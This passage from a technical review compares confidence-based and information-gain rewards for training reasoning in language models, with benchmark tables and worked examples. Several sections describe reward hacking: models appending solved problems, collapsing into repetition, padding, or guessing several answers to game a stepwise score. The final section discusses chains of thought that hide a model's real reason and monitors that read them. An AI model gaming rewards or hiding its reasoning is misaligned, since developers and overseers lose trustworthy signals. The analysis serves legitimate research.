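The correct and faulty derivations reduce entropy equally, and the bare wrong statement reduces it most. Measuring change instead of confidence doesn't help, because the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new probabilities from the old ones gives the same three values here. Only the last column depends on which answer is right.

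A confidence reward can therefore improve accuracy only if the model tends to be more confident when it is right.

### Intuitor

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, make that bet with a method called Intuitor. Its reward is self-certainty, the average divergence between a uniform distribution U and the model's prediction pₜ at each token of its response:

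r = (1/T) Σₜ KL(U ‖ pₜ) = −(1/(T × n)) Σₜ Σⱼ log(n × pₜ(j))

T is the length of the response and n is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The reward is zero if the model assigns every token the same probability, and it grows as the probabilities of unlikely tokens shrink. It has no upper limit, whereas entropy cannot fall below zero.

The researchers trained models with GRPO on the 7,500 MATH training problems, once with self-certainty as the reward and once with a reward for correct answers. These are the percentages of correct answers on MATH500, a 500-problem test set.

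| Model | Before training | Correctness reward | Intuitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 9.0 | 56.0 | 53.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 54.4 | 63.6 | 61.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.6 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 67.4 | 75.8 | 77.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 43.6 | 49.4 | 47.6 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 30.2 | 37.4 | 37.2 |

Intuitor nearly matches the correctness reward throughout. Zhao and colleagues also claim that it transfers better to programming, because on LiveCodeBench, a code-writing test, Qwen2.5-3B rose from 9.3 to 15.3 percent with Intuitor and fell to 8.5 percent with the correctness reward. This advantage is fragile, since Intuitor scored 9.0 percent with a much smaller KL penalty and 8.1 percent with none. On the 7-billion-parameter model, it scored 19.0 percent, against 20.0 percent for the correctness reward.

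Some of the gain comes from learning to respond properly to a chat-style prompt. Before training with Intuitor, the 1.5-billion-parameter model mostly produced repetitive nonsense and solved 0.2 percent of GSM8K's grade-school problems. The much larger Qwen3-14B solved only 48.0 percent before training, fewer than the 67.3 percent solved by Qwen2.5-3B, so its starting score is unlikely to reflect its arithmetic ability. After training, it solved 86.4 percent.

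The model can also learn to exploit the reward. When a frozen copy of the starting model computed the scores, the model being trained learned, after about 100 updates, to append a second, already solved problem to its answer. Its responses became much longer and its accuracy collapsed. Zhao and colleagues report that this doesn't happen when the current model computes the scores, but their first attempt to train the larger models collapsed even though it used the current model. The 7-billion-parameter model already tended to continue with an unrelated problem after solving the given one, and training strengthened this tendency. A simpler prompt, a lower learning rate and more responses per question stabilised the training.

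### RENT

Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, reward low entropy instead. Their method is called RENT, and its reward is the negative of the average entropy over the response:

r = (1/T) Σₜ Σⱼ pₜ(j) log pₜ(j)

They trained six instruction-following models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families on five benchmarks. For four of these, they trained on the test questions without using the answers, which they describe as adapting the model to the test. Only GSM8K had separate training questions.

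The RENT paper gives no scores for correctness-based training and acknowledges that RENT doesn't match it. It compares RENT with a format reward, which gives 1 for putting an answer in the required form, and with a random reward of 0 or 1. The results below are percentages for Qwen2.5-7B. AIME refers to the 2024 competition, which has 30 problems.

| Reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME | Average of five tests |
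|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 90.6 | 76.2 | 11.0 | 50.2 |
| Random | 91.0 | 77.4 | 15.6 | 52.8 |
| Format only | 91.3 | 77.4 | 15.6 | 52.8 |
| Intuitor | 92.9 | 78.3 | 20.0 | 55.5 |
| Majority answer | 93.3 | 82.2 | 17.2 | 55.9 |
| RENT | 91.1 | 82.3 | 27.0 | 57.7 |

The majority-answer reward is 1 when a response gives the same answer as most of the sampled responses. RENT's lead over this reward comes almost entirely from AIME, where ten points correspond to three problems. The random reward produces about a third of RENT's total gain.

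On GSM8K, the only test of new questions, RENT clearly beat the format reward on just one of the six models, Mistral 7B, which scored 49.2 percent with RENT and 39.3 percent with the format reward. On the other five, the scores differed by at most one point, and RENT's was lower on three. This is weak evidence that RENT improves reasoning on unseen questions, although several of the models had little room to improve on GSM8K.

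Prabhudesai and colleagues also checked where in a response the model's confidence best predicts accuracy. Confidence in the last stretch of the response correlated with accuracy much better than confidence in the first, but confidence in the final answer's tokens alone predicted it poorly. A likely reason is that the model has usually settled on the answer by then and only has to copy it, whether it is right or wrong. They warn that RENT could "fail catastrophically" if a model is confidently wrong.

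Zhao and colleagues saw a different failure when they rewarded low entropy. Qwen2.5-1.5B, which already tended to repeat itself, ended up writing the same character whatever the prompt. Qwen2.5-3B at first matched its performance with Intuitor, then declined steadily. Repetitive text is very predictable, so it has low entropy and earns a high reward.

### The sharpening argument

A model's own confidence contains no outside information about which answers are right. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) ask why training on it might still help. They suggest that a model may be better at judging responses than at producing them. It is easy to compute the probability a model gives to a finished response, but finding the most probable response can be computationally intractable, and the model may rarely produce it. They use the term "sharpening" for training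 the model to produce that response more often.

Their theory takes the log-probability of the whole response y under the starting model π₀ as the reward. If a KL penalty of strength β holds the model near its starting point, the best possible policy is

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × exp(log π₀(y | x) / β) = π₀(y | x)^(1 + 1/β)

So training raises every probability to the same power and rescales the results to add up to 1. With three possible responses, the effect is:

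| Response | Before training | β = 1 | β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.01 |

Accuracy rises from 50 to 92 percent if A is correct, but falls from 30 to 7 percent if B is correct. A response that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero. A reward that uses a reference answer could favour B instead, provided the model sometimes writes it.

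The guarantees depend on several assumptions. The starting model must give its favourite response enough probability for sampling to find it, which Huang, Block and colleagues call coverage. A favourite with a probability of 0.001 takes roughly 1,000 samples to find. They prove that any method that can only sample from the starting model and evaluate those samples needs more samples as coverage gets worse. The network must also be able to represent the sharpened policy. For reinforcement learning, the favourite must be more probable than every other response by a fixed factor, since otherwise their rewards are too similar to separate. Active exploration can remove the need for coverage if the set of possible models has enough structure, but the favourite it finds may still be wrong.

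Correctness also depends on the assumption that probable responses are good ones. To test this, Huang, Block and colleagues sampled 50 responses per question and kept the most probable. This beat greedy decoding in 24 of 42 combinations of model and task, so the assumption often holds but is far from reliable.

The theory also covers a simpler case than Intuitor, whose scores come from a model that changes during training, so the responses it scores highest can change too. When Zhao and colleagues rewarded the log-probability of the model's own response, responses quickly became very short and accuracy fell. Each additional token can only lower a response's total probability, so the most probable response may be a short one. Dividing the log-probability by the response's length had the opposite effect, and the model increased its reward by writing longer responses.

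The phrase "only sharpening" describes what the reward can teach more accurately than it describes the effect on test scores, because a habit that training reinforces on one question, such as checking a sum, can make a correct answer to another question much more likely.

### When the reward is a coin toss

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tested how much information about correctness a reward must contain. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with GRPO on DeepScaleR problems and replaced the correctness reward with progressively worse ones. The gains are in percentage points on MATH500.

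| Response earns a reward if | Gain |
|---|---|
| Its answer is correct | 29.1 |
| It matches the starting model's majority answer | 27.1 |
| It matches a majority answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| A coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 |
| It contains an answer in the required box | 13.8 |

The results were much weaker on newer questions and other models. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models, the correctness reward clearly did best, and the others changed the score by −0.4 to 4.5 points. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved with the wrong-answer reward, but Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed flat or got worse with the spurious rewards. Shao and colleagues also tried two published methods, one that rewards majority answers and one that trains on a single example, and both worked on Qwen models but often failed on the others.

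Rewards decided by a coin toss should teach a model nothing, because the advantage is unrelated to the response and the pushes towards and away from any token cancel over many samples. In the February 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, which limits how far one update can move a token's probability. Suppose the limits are 0.8 and 1.2 times the old probability. A token at 0.90 can't reach the upper limit of 1.08, but a downward push stops at 0.72. Clipping therefore restrains downward pushes on likely tokens but not upward ones, which favours whatever the model already tends to do.

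In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one such habit is writing Python code as part of the reasoning, without running it. The model did this in 65 percent of its answers before training and in over 90 percent afterwards. Answers with code were right 60.9 percent of the time, and answers without it 28.0 percent. If those accuracies had stayed the same, raising the share of answers with code from 65 to 90 percent would have added only about 8 points to overall accuracy, and raising it to 100 percent about 11.5, so something else must explain the rest of the 21.4-point gain.

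### Competing explanations

One possible explanation, proposed in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), is that Qwen had seen the test problems in its training data and random rewards help it retrieve the answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this debate, gives the main evidence. Given the first 60 percent of each MATH500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6 percent of the problems, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. On a set of calculations free of this contamination, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Reasoning or Memorization?* adds that the model may already be able to produce an answer but give a low probability to the required format, so accuracy jumps once it learns the format.

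Memory cannot explain everything either. *Probe with Participation Trophies* finds that random rewards improve OLMo 2 on newly generated arithmetic problems, though the model had seemed not to benefit from such rewards. Its most careful experiment trained two checkpoints on identical stored responses with identical random rewards, 16 times each. One checkpoint came from the end of ordinary pretraining and the other from shortly after the developers switched to more selective data. The earlier checkpoint gained 0.6 points on average when trained on its own responses and 2.9 when trained on the later checkpoint's. The later checkpoint gained 4.5 and 13.7 points on the same two sets of responses. The gain therefore depends on both the model and the responses it learns from.

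In another experiment, the same researchers replaced every question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Accuracy in the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5 to 68.5 percent. Without the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5 and 23 percent. The best run exaggerates the effect of a random reward, because choosing it requires the correct answers. Still, it shows that a model can improve greatly without seeing any real questions during training.

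*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes the clipping explanation. According to the summary in *Checking the Checkers*, it argues that the clipping bias is too small to provide a signal and that models outside the Qwen family can improve too. *Exploration vs Exploitation* proposes that stronger models suffer less from random rewards because they write fewer wrong responses that those rewards could reinforce. It also finds that reducing entropy is not enough to improve performance, which weakens the case for RENT. Writing code can't be the general explanation, since *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that spurious rewards helped Llama on two kinds of logic puzzle, where it almost never wrote code. The cause remains unsettled and may differ between models.

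### The control

To show that a reward taught reasoning, a study needs a control run with the same model, prompts, algorithm and number of steps, but with rewards that contain no information about the answer. Only the difference between the two runs supports the claim. A second control that rewards only format is useful because it shows how much of the improvement comes from presenting answers properly.

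The starting model also needs a fair test. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards* and three on confidence rewards. They found that most had reported starting scores well below those in official releases or standardised tests, and that some trained models did worse than a properly tested starting model. According to *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), putting one worked example in the prompt, without any training, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 51.0 to 75.4 percent on MATH500. That is a larger gain than the coin-toss reward produced.

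Developers should repeat the comparison on a second model family and on problems written after the models' training data was collected. By this standard, Intuitor's best result is its 7.0-point gain on OLMo 2, which nearly matched the gain from the correctness reward. Shao and colleagues found that spurious rewards did little for the same model, but their prompts and training problems differed from Intuitor's. A random-reward run in Intuitor's setup would be better evidence. Zhao and colleagues ran that control only on Qwen2.5-3B, where random rewards badly damaged the model.

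A control run for an information-gain reward could compute the real rewards and then shuffle them among the thoughts in each group. This preserves the size and spread of the rewards and removes only the link between a thought and its score. If the method also trains the model on the reference answer, the control should do the same, so that any benefit from SFT appears in both runs.

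## Explanations that repeat the answer or add nothing

An information-gain reward gives higher scores to thoughts that make the right answer more probable, even if they contain no reasoning. Simply stating the answer raises its probability, and a good derivation can include a lot of useless text without lowering the reward. Researchers who score written explanations encountered these problems years before RLP. Some of their remedies depend on conditions that don't hold during training, and newer methods instead score a thought step by step.

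### Four faults

Suppose a model is asked, "A teacher wants to give each of her 27 pupils 2 pencils. Pencils come in packs of 6. How many packs does she need?" The reference answer is 9, and the model gives it a probability of 0.10 without reasoning first. This probability and the ones below are hypothetical.

| Thought | Fault | Probability of 9 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| "27 × 2 is 54, and 54 ÷ 6 is 9" | None | 0.95 | 2.25 |
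| "The answer is 9" | Early answer | 0.95 | 2.25 |
| "I need to find the number of packs" | Restatement | 0.10 | 0 |
| "27 × 2 is 54, and 54 ÷ 6 is 9. So nine packs. That makes nine" | Padding | 0.95 | 2.25 |
| "It must be 9, which sounds right for a class" | Justification | 0.95 | 2.25 |
| "It must be 5, which sounds right for a class" | Justification | 0.02 | −1.61 |

A model may state the answer early without deriving it, or justify an answer it has already chosen. Both earn as much information-gain reward as a derivation when the answer is right, and both are penalised when it is wrong. Padding, meaning steps added after the answer is settled, doesn't change the reward.

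A thought that only restates the question gets a reward of zero, but whether training makes it more or less likely depends on the other thoughts in its group. If most of them help, the restatement is below average and becomes less likely. If most of them hurt, as the first thoughts about proofs did in Meta's comparison, the restatement is above average and becomes more likely.

Justifications are hard to recognise because the text doesn't show when the model settled on its answer, and finding out takes separate tests. Sometimes the model adopts a user's wrong answer and argues for it. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) uses information gain to discourage this. Each step earns a reward for bringing the model closer to the correct answer, so steps that defend the user's mistake should score badly.

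### Leakage-adjusted simulatability

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, asked whether an explanation helps an observer predict what a model will answer. Their observer, or simulator, was a small language model called T5. For a question x, an explanation e and the model's answer ŷ, the effect of the explanation is

effect = 1[ŷ | x, e] − 1[ŷ | x]

Each bracket equals 1 if the simulator correctly predicts ŷ from the information after the bar, and 0 otherwise. This is an information gain that uses correct predictions instead of log-probabilities. Here ŷ is the model's own answer, which may be wrong.

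An explanation leaks if the simulator can predict ŷ from e alone, without the question. The LAS score averages the effect separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations, then takes the mean of the two averages:

LAS = ½ (mean effect when e leaks + mean effect when e does not leak)

Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak and raise the simulator's accuracy by 30 points, while the other ten lower it by 10 points. The plain average is 26 points, but LAS is only 10 because it gives the two groups equal weight.

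Hase and colleagues don't regard a leak as a fault in itself, because a good explanation usually makes its conclusion obvious. They estimate that human explanations leak the answer about 85 percent of the time in CoS-E, a set of commonsense questions, and about 97 percent of the time in e-SNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

LAS does not penalise explanations that justify a given answer. The researchers compared models that explained a given answer with models that wrote the explanation from the question alone. On the commonsense questions, with the design that worked best, explanations of given answers scored 10.3, those written from the question alone scored 3.8, and human explanations scored 14.7. Explanations of given answers also scored higher with the second design and on the sentence pairs. Human ratings were no safer as a measure, since whether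 an explanation leaked the answer predicted crowd workers' ratings better than whether it helped the simulator.

Hase and colleagues also trained models with a reward that subtracts the leak:

r = α p(ŷ | x, e) − (1 − α) p(ŷ | e)

Here α sets the balance between helping the simulator and avoiding leaks. Reinforcement learning with this reward was unstable, and on the commonsense questions it lowered one model's LAS from −1.3 to −9.2. A related method that passed approximate gradients through the simulator reduced that model's leakage rate from 86 to 75 percent. However, only one of the method's four changes in LAS across models and datasets was statistically significant.

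The subtraction would work poorly for mathematics. Anyone who reads "27 × 2 is 54, and 54 ÷ 6 is 9" can guess the answer without seeing the question, so the subtraction would penalize this derivation just as it would penalize the bare answer.

### REV and the empty explanation

Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, changed the baseline. They compare an explanation with an empty one that only joins the question and the answer into a sentence. For the question of where to keep mushrooms fresh, the empty explanation says that mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator. If b is this sentence, r the explanation and y the answer it supports, the score is

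REV = log g(y | r, b) − log g′(y | b)

Here g and g′ are T5 models. g is trained to predict the answer from both texts, and g′ from the empty sentence alone. If g′ gives "refrigerator" a probability of 0.60, and g gives it 0.90 when the explanation adds that cold slows the growth of mould, the score is 0.41. An explanation that repeats the empty sentence should score about zero.

Human explanations on e-SNLI had an average REV score of only 0.08, compared with 0.79 on ECQA, another set of commonsense questions with explanations. Chen, Brahman and colleagues attribute the low score to explanations that follow a template such as "A implies B". On ECQA, REV also ranked four sources of explanations in the same order as human judges, while LAS reversed two of them. Like the judges, REV scored justifications written after the model's answer above explanations written before it.

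The researchers also used REV to score chains of thought from GPT-3 and LaMDA, an older Google model, on commonsense questions. GPT-3 answered 77 percent correctly and LaMDA 59 percent, but their average REV scores were similar, at 0.92 and 0.99. The chains of thought supported wrong answers about as well as right ones. An information-gain reward would distinguish right answers from wrong ones because it scores the chain of thought against the reference answer, whereas REV scored it against the model's own answer.

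### RORA and the words that give the answer away

REV needs an empty explanation that leaves the answer uncertain. But that sentence contains the answer, so g′ may already predict it with near certainty and leave nothing for a good explanation to add. Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, raise this objection and propose a different remedy. They keep the ordinary no-explanation baseline but train the predictor to ignore words that leak the answer. This takes three stages:

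1. A small model learns to predict the answer from the explanation alone, and the program marks the words on which its prediction most depends. The model is deliberately weak so that it picks up shortcuts and not reasoning.
2. A second model rewrites the marked words to fit each possible answer. For a yes-or-no question, this gives one version that leans towards yes and another that leans towards no.
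3. An evaluator learns to predict the true answer from all versions, with a penalty if the best predictor differs between them. Since the rewritten words no longer indicate the true answer, the evaluator has to rely on the rest.

The final score is an average over the test questions:

RORA = mean of [log p_Φ(y | x, r) − log p_Θ(y | x)]

Here Φ is the evaluator from stage 3 and Θ is a model trained without explanations. Except for the special training of Φ, this is the average information gain.

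Jiang and colleagues tested the method on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts to answer. For the question of whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse, the human explanation lists facts about people and horses. The researchers compared human explanations like this with three artificial ones.

| Score | Facts | Facts, then the answer | Question and answer joined | Answer alone |
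|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gain | 0.121 | 0.673 | 0.505 | 0.673 |
| REV | −0.038 | 0.145 | −0.005 | 0.147 |
| RORA | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.043 | 0.038 |

The plain gain for the bare answer is close to 0.693 nats, which is the gain from raising the correct answer's probability from 50% to 100%. RORA scores the facts almost the same with or without the stated answer, and about three times as high as the bare answer. REV ranks the bare answer highest here, though it ranked the explanations sensibly on ECQA, where each question has its own answer options.

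RORA scores also correlated better with human judgements of individual explanations, at 0.36 compared with 0.05 for REV. The plain gain still ranked four language models in the same order as the human judges did, based on explanations the models wrote. But it failed badly on explanations that the researchers had built to leak the answer.

Using RORA as a training reward would be difficult. The model's writing changes during training, so the words that leak the answer would change too, and developers would have to keep retraining the evaluator. Stage 2 also needs a manageable set of possible answers, so it suits multiple-choice tests but not proofs. RORA doesn't check facts either, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge.

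### When the writer cannot see the answer

In most of this research, the writer of the explanation knew which answer to support and could copy it without risk of being wrong. During training with an information-gain reward, the model writes its thought before the program inserts the reference answer, so any answer it states in the thought is a guess. As the multiplication example showed, a wrong guess can lower the reward more than a right one raises it.

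The same is true of any calibrated model. In the earlier example, a model gives two possible answers probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30. If a thought states the more likely answer without any further work, raising its probability to 0.99, the average log-probability falls by 0.78 nats while the average probability rises by 0.12. A logarithmic reward therefore discourages the guess and a probability reward encourages it. If the model is underconfident, a logarithmic reward may also encourage the guess, because stating the more likely answer may then raise the average log-probability.

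The logarithm also doesn't correct for padding or a lucky guess on one question. A single score for the whole thought can't show which part helped.

### Marginal Information Gain

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Intrinsic Rewards for Reasoning in Large Language Models*, measure the gain after every step. Their method, Marginal Information Gain or MIG, makes the model write numbered steps. After each one, the program inserts the reference answer and computes its log-probability, averaged over the answer's tokens. Write ℓ₀ for this score before the first step and ℓₖ for the score after step k. The method keeps a record of the best score so far and credits a step only for beating it:

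hₖ = max(hₖ₋₁, ℓₖ), starting from h₀ = ℓ₀

gₖ = max(0, ℓₖ − hₖ₋₁)

Here hₖ is the record after step k and gₖ is the credit for that step. The following five-step thought about the pencils has a redundant second step and a mistaken third step. The probabilities are again hypothetical.

| Step | Probability of 9 | Change in log-probability | MIG credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No thought | 0.10 | | |
| 1. "27 pupils with 2 pencils each need 54" | 0.40 | +1.39 | 1.39 |
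| 2. "So the class needs 54 pencils in all" | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| 3. "A pack serves 6 pupils, so divide 27 by 6" | 0.15 | −0.98 | 0 |
| 4. "No, a pack holds 6 pencils, so divide 54 by 6" | 0.60 | +1.39 | 0.41 |
| 5. "54 ÷ 6 is 9" | 0.95 | +0.46 | 0.46 |
| Total | | 2.25 | 2.25 |

The totals use unrounded values. Step 4 raises the log-probability by 1.39 nats, but 0.98 of that only recovers what was lost in step 3, so the reward for step 4 is 0.41. Rewarding every rise would give a total of 3.23 nats, and the model could increase that total by making mistakes and correcting them. OPERA's count of helpful steps has a similar weakness. Under MIG, a detour that never raises the log-probability above its previous high leaves the total unchanged.

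Adding up the credits gives a simple result:

total = highest score reached − score before the first step

If a thought ends at its best score, as this one does, the MIG total equals the ordinary information gain per answer token. The two differ when a thought ends below its best score. If the model stopped after step 3, the ordinary gain would be 0.41 nats, but MIG would still give 1.39 for the progress in step 1. They also differ when a thought never improves on the starting score, because MIG is then zero and the ordinary gain is negative. Thoughts in a group that never beat the no-thought baseline all get the same score, so the baseline affects training, as it does in RLPR.

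The default version adds up the credits in each thought, compares the total with those of the other thoughts in the group, and applies the resulting advantage to all the reasoning tokens. Despite its name, it does not reward steps individually. If the pencil thought's total is above average, training reinforces its redundant step and its wrong turn as strongly as the rest.

### Results and ablations of MIG

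The full method combines the MIG total with rewards for a correct answer and a valid format, plus a small imitation term that trains the model to reproduce its own correct, well-formatted responses. Wang, Wang and colleagues trained 3-billion-parameter models on eight datasets, four of them with images, and compared the method with training on the correctness and format rewards alone. In single runs, the full method did better on all eight, by 2.2 points on GSM8K, 2.5 on MATH and up to 11 on a set of science questions.

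To see which parts mattered, they trained similar models on broader data. The columns below give average accuracy on four text tests and four image tests.

| Training | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.1 | 50.5 |
| Correctness and format | 63.9 | 54.2 |
| Log-probability after the whole thought | 60.5 | 49.8 |
| MIG and format | 63.0 | 52.1 |
| Correctness, format and MIG | 64.9 | 53.0 |
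| The same, with imitation | 65.1 | 59.0 |

Adding MIG to the correctness reward raised the text average by 1.0 point and lowered the image average by 1.2. Most of the full method's advantage on images depends on the imitation term, which added 6.0 points. No run combined correctness and imitation without MIG, so the gains on the eight datasets don't show how much MIG contributed. In the MATH experiments, a version without imitation beat the correctness reward by 2.8 points, which is some evidence that MIG helps. But that version also accepted several wordings of each reference answer, which may account for part of the lead.

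Wang, Wang and colleagues attribute MIG's lead over the whole-thought log-probability to locating progress within the thought. This is doubtful because MIG's formula also gives each thought a single total. When every thought in a group ends at its best point, the two rewards rank the thoughts the same way. Such thoughts seem to be common. On 84 GSM8K problems, the researchers measured how often the model reached the correct answer when it continued from points within each thought. This success rate had a rank correlation of 0.671 with the MIG total and 0.670 with the plain difference between the last and first scores.

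Dividing the same total credit among individual steps did not help either. That variant scored 64.4 on text, compared with 64.9 for the version without imitation, which was otherwise the same. Each was run only once, so a half-point difference is too small to rank them.

The scores after each step do measure progress reasonably well. Across 225 intermediate points in those 84 thoughts, the log-probability of the reference answer had a rank correlation of 0.62 with the success rate of sampled continuations, compared with only 0.25 for a step's position in the thought. Computing the scores lengthened training by about 7 percent.

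The image experiments, including those behind the image figures in the last two rows of the table, also measure an information gain for the image. The program scores the reference answer after the same thought, once with the real image and once with a blank one. It then multiplies the MIG and correctness rewards by a number between 0 and 1 that rises with the difference between the two scores. Removing this multiplier from the full method lowered the average from 59.0 to 56.1. However, if a thought states an answer read off a chart, the image is no longer needed to predict that answer. When the two scores are equal, the multiplier is 0.38, so the comparison can penalise a thought for stating an answer that was correctly read from the image.

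### Gains per segment

Wang, Qiang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Think*, wanted to reduce padding. They first measured it by stopping two small reasoning models at up to 30 points in their thoughts about competition mathematics and asking for an answer each time. Accuracy peaked after about 16 to 20 segments and then fell. On the easiest questions, long thoughts lowered accuracy by more than 5 percent. A reward based only on the final answer doesn't discourage padding, because it includes no penalty for extra segments.

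Their method, L2T, gives segment k the reward

rₖ = J(after segment k) − J(before segment k) − β × penalty

J is the model's probability of answering correctly. The penalty estimates how much unnecessary information the segment would store in the model's weights if it caused an update, though the weights don't change while the model writes. The coefficient β, set to 0.6, controls the penalty's strength. The researchers approximate the penalty with a squared quantity, which can't be negative.

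If J equals the probability of 9, the differences in J over the five pencil steps would be +0.30, 0, −0.25, +0.45 and +0.35. They add up to 0.85, the probability at the end minus the probability at the start. A redundant step doesn't change this sum, so the penalty is needed to discourage padding. If the penalty were 0.02 per step after multiplying by β, the second step's reward would be −0.02.

Wang, Qiang and colleagues trained DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, a small mathematics model, on 919 older AIME questions. The figures are averages over five mathematics tests. The second column shows the same comparison for a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

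| Training | DeepScaleR 1.5B | R1-Distill 1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5 | 44.9 |
| Correct final answer | 55.0 | 46.0 |
| Correct answer with a length penalty | 50.8 | 42.0 |
| L2T | 57.8 | 49.2 |

The L2T paper reports that L2T needed about half as many tokens as training on the final answer alone. A plain length penalty made both models worse than before training, probably because it penalizes useful steps as much as useless ones. In L2T, the gain in J can offset the penalty on a useful segment. According to the paper's ablations, both the gain and the penalty contribute to the result.

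### Gains per turn

An agent that searches the web works in turns, each with some reasoning, a query and the results. Information Gain-based Policy Optimization (IGPO), introduced in 2025, rewards each turn except the last according to how much more probable the correct answer has become. The last turn gets the reward for the final answer.

Among later papers, *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026) describes the turn reward as a difference in log-probability, while *A²TGPO* (2026) describes it as a change in probability. These two measures can rank the same pair of searches in opposite orders. A search that raises the answer's probability from 0.01 to 0.10 gains 2.30 nats and 0.09 in probability, while one that raises it from 0.50 to 0.95 gains 0.64 nats and 0.45 in probability.

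Unlike thoughts, search results bring in information from outside the model. If a retrieved page states the answer, the large gain is deserved, since finding that page was the task. *IG-Search* (2026) compares the retrieved documents with randomly chosen ones, which removes any gain that comes just from having text in the context. It found that the first search in a sequence gains the most and later ones progressively less, which would be expected if later searches mostly confirm what the agent already knows.

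Other methods change how they measure the gain:

- *PRInTS* (2025) lets the model finish the task several times from each step and measures how the share of correct answers changes. If two of eight attempts succeed before a step and six after it, the formula gives a score of (6/8 − 2/8) × 8/2 = 2. This is slower than reading off a likelihood, but it measures whether the model can finish the task, and it serves to train a separate model that scores steps.
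- Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *InfoPO*, give credit to a turn if the user's or tool's reply changes what the agent does next, compared with hiding that reply. This term needs no reference answer. A misleading reply also changes the agent's behaviour, so they combine the term with a reward for completing the task, and report results 14 to 16 percent better than GRPO-based methods.

*CIGPO* (2026) applies turn rewards to agents that read evidence over several turns. It argues that these rewards may help mainly because they still vary when all the final answers in a group get the same reward, rather than because they identify useful turns. In that case the correctness reward teaches the model nothing, and almost any score that distinguishes the attempts would provide a signal. This could also explain part of MIG's effect. Its term has a weight of only 0.01, against 1 for correctness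 and format, so it should matter most when those rewards are equal across the group.

### Padding and early guesses

Scoring each step removes padding only if the score affects that step's own tokens and a step that adds nothing gets a negative advantage. The default version of MIG fails the first condition because it applies one advantage to the whole thought.

Extra steps may even raise the MIG reward a little, because, as Wang, Wang and colleagues acknowledge, a longer thought has more chances to set a record through noise. If each score varied randomly by about 0.1 nats around the same level, the best of 20 scores would on average be 0.07 nats higher than the best of five. They print two text examples, and the MIG model wrote more steps in both than the model trained on correctness. In one, the MIG model took 20 steps and correctly solved a problem that needed two rounds of calculation,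 while the other model wrote seven steps and stopped after the first round. In the other, the MIG model split a simple equation into 19 steps and got the wrong answer because of a sign error in one of them, while the other model wrote five steps.

IGPO scores each turn separately but then adds discounted rewards from later turns to that score. A useless search just before a successful one therefore receives much of the successful one's reward. The best evidence that training can remove padding comes from L2T, which applies an explicit penalty to each segment.

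Some step rewards are more likely to encourage early guesses than a single score for the whole thought. In the earlier example with probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30, stating the likelier answer lost 0.78 nats on average because wrong guesses lowered the score so much. MIG gives a wrong guess zero, so the average becomes 0.70 × log(0.99 / 0.70), a gain of 0.24 nats. L2T measures gains in probability, so this guess also earns a positive reward on average before L2T's penalty. IGPO's discounting rewards speed too, because the first turn gets more credit for a gain that comes sooner. This is usually desirable for a search agent, but it encourages a model working through a problem to state the answer before deriving it.

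MIG's record also allows an easier trick. On a question it can't solve, a model could propose 8 packs in one step, 9 in the next and 10 in the one after. If mentioning 9 briefly makes it the most likely answer, the model keeps that credit even after moving on to 10. A whole-thought gain would measure only where the thought ended. Wang, Wang and colleagues don't report such behaviour, and a reliable derivation would still earn more. Their correctness reward offers limited protection because it checks only the final answer, not the guesses the model dropped along the way.

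## Making the answer depend on the written reasoning

MIG and L2T reward steps that bring a model closer to the right answer, but they don't test whether those steps describe how the model got there. A thought can make the reference answer far more probable while leaving out the model's real reason for giving it. Suppose a model that screens loan applications has learned to reject people from certain postcodes. Its thought about one applicant mentions only a short credit history, not the postcode, and concludes that the loan is risky. "Reject" is very likely after that text, so if the reference answer is "reject", the information gain is high.

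*Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling* (Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) cites two such findings from 2023. Turpin and colleagues showed that when something in the prompt biases a model's answer, the written reasoning often doesn't mention it. Lanham and colleagues altered the written reasoning and found that the final answer did not always change.

These gaps matter most to people who oversee models by reading their thoughts. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor as an automated system that reads a model's thoughts and other relevant information, and flags suspicious or potentially harmful interactions. Developers could then block the response, replace it with a safer action or examine it more closely. Training normally rewards the answer and shapes the thought only indirectly, so a thought may contain things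 that models learn to keep out of their answers, such as an intention to misbehave. Korbak and colleagues warn that a thought does not capture all of a model's reasoning.

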